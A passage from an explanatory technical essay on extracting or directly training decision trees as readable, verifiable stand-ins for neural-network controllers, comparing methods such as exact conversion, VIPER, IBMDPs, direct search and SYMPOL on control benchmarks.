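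| on | off | a + w > 0, a ≤ 4 | a + w − 1 | right if a + w > 1 |
| on | on | a + w > 0, a > 4 | w − a + 7 | right if w − a > −7 |

The score in the second row is always negative because a is above 4. The first two cases therefore lead to the same action, and the tree needs only five leaves:

```
a + w <= 0: push left
a + w > 0:
|  a <= 4:
|  |  a + w <= 1: push left
|  |  a + w > 1: push right
|  a > 4:
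|  |  w - a <= -7: push left
|  |  w - a > -7: push right
```

This tree contains a fault that would not appear in a log recorded while the pole stayed nearly upright. If the pole isn't turning, the network pushes right when the pole leans right by more than 1 degree but less than 7. At 7 degrees or more, it pushes left, which makes the pole fall faster.

The number of cases can double with every unit, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) explains. For a network with two layers of 64 units, that makes 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, on-off patterns, but most of them can't occur. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches between on and off along a straight line. Since 32 lines can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, 32 such units can produce at most 529 of their 4.3 billion patterns.

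Chang, Dahlin and colleagues take advantage of this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (2023). Before adding a branch, their program uses linear programming to check whether any state could reach it. The program turns their demonstration network, which has one hidden unit, into a tree with three leaves.

They also derive an upper limit on the number of leaves in the tree. For a pole-balancing network with four inputs and one layer of 8 units, the limit is 326. For the network that drives the car in a valley, which has two inputs and two layers of 32 units, it is about 1.1 million. Every conversion took less than a minute, so the actual tree for the car must have been much smaller. But the limit rises steeply with the number of inputs and layers. For pole balancing with two layers of 64 units, it is over 900 billion.

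In this approach, the network runs the machine and the tree is only for checking. Chang and colleagues tested whether the car reaches the hilltop in time from every start in a small interval, and whether the pole is still within 12 degrees of vertical at the end of a run. Checking the tree was up to 21 times as fast as checking the network for the car, and up to twice as fast for the pole. The tree saves time because the solver doesn't have to recompute at every step which hidden units are on. Even so, some checks did not finish within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours).

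Comparing an exact tree with its network is fairer than the comparison with Reluplex, because the two controllers behave identically. The speed-up is much smaller in this comparison, which suggests that much of VIPER's advantage comes from replacing the network with a simpler controller.

Exact trees are hard for a reader to use because every test can be a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the tree has as many cases as the network. Monke and colleagues concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. Their method also covers recurrent networks. For units with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, it first needs an approximation made of straight pieces, so the tree is no longer exact.

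*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents two ways to turn a network into a decision tree, an exact conversion and a method called Extended C-Net. Extended C-Net fits a tree to the network's last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to rewrite the tree's tests in terms of the original inputs. In the paper's experiments, Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees, but the exact conversion had better fidelity.

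One can also design the network to be equivalent to a tree from the start. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) describes a network with two ReLU units for every test in a tree and one output for every leaf. This network always makes the same decision as the tree, so a program can convert it back into an exactly equivalent tree after training.

### Limits on the disagreement

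If an exact tree is too large, the next best option would be a smaller tree with a proven limit on how often it disagrees with the network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives such limits for a model and its copy. The method needs example inputs but not their correct outputs. In one experiment with language models that classified Amazon reviews, the limits were tight enough to be informative, but the copies were neural networks, not trees. The limits apply to the average over new inputs of the same kind, so a copy could still differ greatly from the model in a few states.

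*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves a different kind of guarantee, for an algorithm that converts networks into trees in a reasonable amount of time. The algorithm needs access to the network's internal representation as well as its outputs, and it assumes that this representation encodes the paths of a tree linearly. A network trained to control a robot may not meet that condition.

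For a controller, an upper bound on the share of runs that contain any disagreement would be more useful. The network's accident probability can exceed the tree's by at most this share, since all other runs are identical. If the drones' trees had a true collision probability of 0.3%, about 430 separate runs without a disagreement would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the networks' collision probability is below 1%. But at 97.9% fidelity, each tree disagrees with its network about four times in a 200-step run, so 430 runs without a disagreement are practically impossible.

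## Extracting rules or training them directly

Every disagreement between a tree and its network limits what we can learn about the network from the tree. If a small tree can control the machine well enough, an engineer could train one directly and use it instead of the network, so there would be no need to check how faithful it is.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for training readable models directly in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. A readable copy can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't trust any of them. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

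The 90% argument is weaker when engineers can query the controller. They can check whether the tree and the network choose the same action in any state, so they know which 10% of the explanations to discard.

But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, which is Rudin's other main point. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Querying COMPAS on the cases in the data wouldn't settle this, because it and the linear model could give the same answers on those cases.

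Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers improved performance much more by reading the models and correcting the data.

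These are all prediction tasks, where each answer is independent of the others and the inputs already have clear meanings. Whether a small tree can also match a network at control varies a lot between tasks.

### A good teacher with an awkward strategy

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) object to extraction for a different reason in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*. A network that controls excellently can still be a poor source for extracting a tree, because its strategy may be hard to write as a tree even when an equally good strategy would be easy.

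Suppose a neural network steers a robot around a pond. The robot starts at a point (x, y) in a square field, with both coordinates between 0 and 1. The left and right routes each earn 100 points from anywhere in the field, and stopping earns nothing. The network goes right if y is greater than x and left otherwise. It may have learned this behaviour by accident, since training never penalised it.

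A tree with one leaf, "always go right", earns the full 100 points but matches the network in only half of the states. A program that imitates the network will therefore build a staircase along the diagonal instead. As in the earlier diagonal example, it needs 50 leaves to reach 99% agreement, but the one-leaf tree already earns the robot just as many points.

VIPER weights each state by the gap in value between its best and worst actions, but this doesn't help here. Stopping is worth 0 and the best route is worth 100, so every state gets a weight of 100 and the weighting leaves the training set unchanged.

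The staircase does real damage when the tree is small and has something else to learn. Suppose that the robot must stop and recharge when its battery is low, that driving on then earns nothing, and that such states make up 2% of the training examples. A tree with two leaves is enough for a perfect return:

```
battery low: stop
battery not low: go right
```

CART won't find the two-leaf tree that tests the battery. The examples are 49% "left", 49% "right" and 2% "stop", which gives a Gini impurity of 0.519. Testing the battery lowers this by 0.029, while testing whether x is above 0.5 lowers it by 0.120, so CART tests x first and then y on each side. The resulting four-leaf tree agrees with the network in about 85% of states, compared with 51% for the two-leaf tree, but it never tests the battery. VIPER's weights again make no difference, because the weight is also 100 when the battery is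 low. Further rounds of data collection might help, but only if they raised the share of low-battery examples to about 8%.

This can be fixed without giving up the network. Craven suggested relabelling near-ties as "either". Here that would turn 98% of the labels into "either route", and CART would test the battery first. The method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* masks equivalent actions before the tree imitates the network, which would work here if the method recognised the two routes as equivalent. So the example is an argument against copying the network's action in every state, but not necessarily against using a network to train a tree.

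### Making a network build the tree

Topin and colleagues get around the problem by changing the task that the network learns. At each step, the part of the network that chooses actions receives no sensor readings. It receives only a lower and an upper limit for each reading, which start at the ends of the sensor's range. It can then do one of two things:

- test a reading against a threshold, which narrows the limits and costs a small penalty
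- take an action, which resets the limits for the next step

Since the choice depends only on the limits, the sequence of tests is always a path through a decision tree. After training, a program writes out the whole tree by following both possible results of every test, and this tree behaves exactly as the network did. The penalty discourages tests that don't improve the return.

One of the test tasks is a road 50 units long with three lanes. Lane 1 has no potholes, but driving in it earns 10% fewer points than driving in the others. Hitting a pothole in lane 2 or 3 loses 5 points, about as much as a driver loses by staying in lane 1 for the entire road. A perfect driver earns 50 points by weaving between lanes 2 and 3, and a tree with a single leaf earns about 45 by staying in lane 1.

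When Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the trees, those from their new method used lane 1 wherever they lacked the tests to avoid the potholes. VIPER's trees imitated the weaving imperfectly and hit potholes, so they earned less reward at the same depth. Without a depth limit, the results were closer. VIPER averaged 46.3, and the new method averaged 45.4, 46.9 or 49.2, depending on the learning algorithm. In a production task with seven kinds of item, both methods found perfect strategies, but VIPER's trees were 6 tests deep, while those from the best version of the new method averaged 3.9.

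The changed task is harder to learn than the original because the network has to choose its tests without the full readings, which makes the task only partially observable. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) shows that one can remove this difficulty when the underlying problem is supervised learning, but control is a different kind of problem.

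### Searching for the best small tree

If the task is small enough, a program can search for the best tree without a teacher. Vos and Verwer, whose trees did better than VIPER's at crossing the slippery ice, treat the search as a single optimisation problem. For every state and action, a variable represents how often the controller takes that action in that state. One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with the task's transition probabilities, and another forces the actions to fit a tree with at most seven tests. A standard solver then maximises the return. It also computes an upper bound on the return, so it can sometimes prove that no tree within the size limit does better.

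They compared this with VIPER on 13 tasks, giving each method up to two hours. VIPER's teacher was an exact optimal solution. The table shows scores for six of the tasks, where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal play with no limit on size.

| Task | States | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 3D grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repairing a computer network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
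| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On the 13 tasks, direct search did better on eight, tied on three and did worse on two. In eight tasks its trees came close to the unrestricted optimum, which supports Rudin's view that readable models often perform nearly as well as unrestricted ones. The solver proved its tree optimal in seven.

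Unlike the other results, the XOR result is due to a weakness in the tree learner. In that task, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two readings is high. A tree with three tests can express this rule perfectly, but neither reading separates the actions by itself, so CART has no good basis for choosing the first test. A program that searched over whole trees could imitate the same teacher without error, so dropping the teacher isn't necessary.

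The method needs every transition probability, and its run time can grow exponentially. It already fell well behind VIPER on tic-tac-toe, which has only 2,424 states.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) scales the search up considerably. Its program starts with a large set of possible trees. For each state, it finds the actions that at least one of these trees would take. It then computes the best controller that uses only those actions, even if no single tree could represent it. No tree in the set can have a higher return than this controller, so the program discards the set if the controller's return is no better than that of the best tree found so far. Otherwise, it checks whether a tree in the set can represent the controller, and splits the set if none can.

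They illustrate the benefit with a small maze. The best strategy reaches the exit in an average of 12.8 steps but needs a decision tree four tests deep. A slightly different route takes 13.3 steps but needs a tree only two tests deep. A program that copies the best strategy would never find the second route.

With up to 20 minutes per problem, the new method did about as well as Vos and Verwer's on small tasks and usually much better on larger ones. It was also compared with dtControl, a program that turns a fixed optimal strategy into a tree. For one task with a million states, dtControl's tree had 393,000 tests, while the new method found an optimal tree with no tests, which always takes the same action, or a random one where that action isn't available.

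This is the same problem as in the pond example, on a huge scale, but it is probably less severe for networks. dtControl copied a strategy from a table, and the program that computed the table could choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, so its choices would probably be easier to describe.

Direct search also fails when every good tree is large. For one such task, with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues started from dtControl's tree and searched for smaller replacements for its branches, one at a time. This cut the tree from 236 tests to 22 and reduced the return by less than 1%. Copying and direct search work well together here because the copy provides a good controller and the search removes unnecessary detail.

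### Searching with only a simulator

Both of these methods need a complete model of the task. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a deterministic simulator. Its program takes every tree up to a certain size, with thresholds from a fixed list, and runs it in the simulator.

There are far too many possible trees to run them all. With 20 thresholds for each of the pole's four readings, there are 80 possible tests. A tree of a given shape with three tests has four leaves, each assigned one of two actions, so it has 80³ × 2⁴, or about 8 million, versions. With seven tests, it has about 5 × 10¹⁵.

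The program skips most of the trees by checking which readings occurred during a run. Suppose a tree tests whether the angle is at least 1 degree, and the smallest angle that passed this test was 2.3 degrees. A threshold of 2 degrees would have led to the same run, so the program tries 3 degrees next. For the car in a valley, with trees two tests deep, this reduced the number of trees it had to run from 518,000 to 20,000.

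With at most six tests, the search took an average of 40 seconds for pole balancing, 14 for the car and 5 for a pendulum. Finer thresholds make the search much slower. For the car, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per reading raised the average time from 6 seconds to 446.

The search finds the best tree for the chosen thresholds and starting states, but that tree could still fail from a starting state that the researchers didn't include. They also didn't compare their trees with extracted ones, so the experiments show that the search is practical for small problems but don't show that it beats extraction.

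### Training a tree by gradient descent

Larger tasks need a method that improves a tree gradually, as training does for a network. Gradient descent is hard to use for this because each test in a tree has only two results. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the tree's output, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly. SYMPOL computes a smooth value between 0 and 1 for each test in the tree and rounds it to get the result. It uses the rounded values to choose actions but ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust the tree. The controller is therefore an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training. A network estimates how good each state is, but only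 during training.

The table compares SYMPOL with trees extracted from networks by a form of DAgger. Higher is better.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Extracted, depth 5 | Extracted, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Two-link arm | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| Car in a valley | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Spacecraft landing | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
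| Door and key | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Crossing lava, larger grid | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50 nodes on the first five tasks, compared with 60 and 292 for the extracted trees. VIPER did about as well as DAgger on the tasks where the researchers could use it. Its pole-balancing trees scored 457 and 480 out of 500. VIPER's well-known perfect score came from an easier, 200-step version of the task.

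Extraction works about as well as direct training for the car, the arm and the door, and much worse for the pendulum and the lava. On the landing task, both kinds of tree do poorly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, describes the training as free of information loss. This is true in the sense that the tree being trained is also the final tree, but that tree can still perform worse than a network. On the landing task, it scored almost 300 points less.

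Larger extracted trees do much better on these tasks. Ringer and Tokic's unpruned trees averaged −207 on the pendulum and 233 on the landing task. On a version of the landing task with continuous thrust, even their pruned trees with 29 to 33 leaves averaged between 168 and 206. SYMPOL's trees, which are about as large as those pruned trees, scored −57.

The comparison between the two studies isn't fair, because they used different teachers and different versions of the task, and Ringer and Tokic did not train any trees directly. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that direct training is always the better way to get a small tree. Pruning by return is also a form of direct optimisation, with the network supplying the starting point. Dhebar and colleagues improved their spacecraft tree in a similar way, by adjusting its weights to increase the return.

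### Why people still start with a network

Networks are usually easier to train than trees. Changing the first test in a tree can send most states down a different path and undo the training of the lower branches. To keep SYMPOL stable, Marton and colleagues had to gradually increase the amount of experience collected between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. Removing this increase or any of their other adjustments made the results worse.

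There were exceptions with A2C, a less stable learning algorithm. On the car task, the network scored 0 and SYMPOL scored 58. The network balanced the pole perfectly, but the trees extracted from it scored only 223 and 295, so a network with a good return isn't necessarily easy to copy.

An engineer who only wants a readable controller can try both approaches and keep the tree that works best, regardless of its fidelity to the network. That tree becomes the controller, so anything a reader finds in it is true of the controller in use.

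Marton and colleagues give an example of this advantage. One of their trees learned to guide an agent across a room with lava in it to a goal in the top right corner. When they read the tree, they saw that it only avoided lava and kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. The tree had no rule for finding the goal, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. They retrained the tree with random positions, and the agent then looked for the goal and reached it.

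Networks trained on the original room had the same fault, but the researchers had to change the task to show this, as they did with the Pong controllers.

### When the network is already in use

Sometimes people need to understand a particular network, such as one that runs a set of lifts, docks a ship, or may have caused an accident under investigation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* starts from this situation, with an existing agent whose behaviour people want to understand. A tree trained directly on the same task does not help, because its training does not depend on what that network does.

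Rudin would replace the network, at least if its decisions are important enough. That is good advice when a readable controller performs as well and the person asking can replace the network, but a regulator or a customer often can't. Rudin acknowledges that companies can profit from keeping a model secret, and sees no way around this except through policy. In the meantime, someone outside the company may be able to query the network but not inspect its weights, and queries are enough for black-box extraction.

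The best tree for the robot at the pond depends on the purpose. The two-leaf tree is the better controller, since it gets the maximum score and anyone can check it at a glance. The 50-leaf staircase is better for predicting which side of the pond the robot will take when the network is driving. It is right in 99% of cases, while the two-leaf tree is wrong about half the time.
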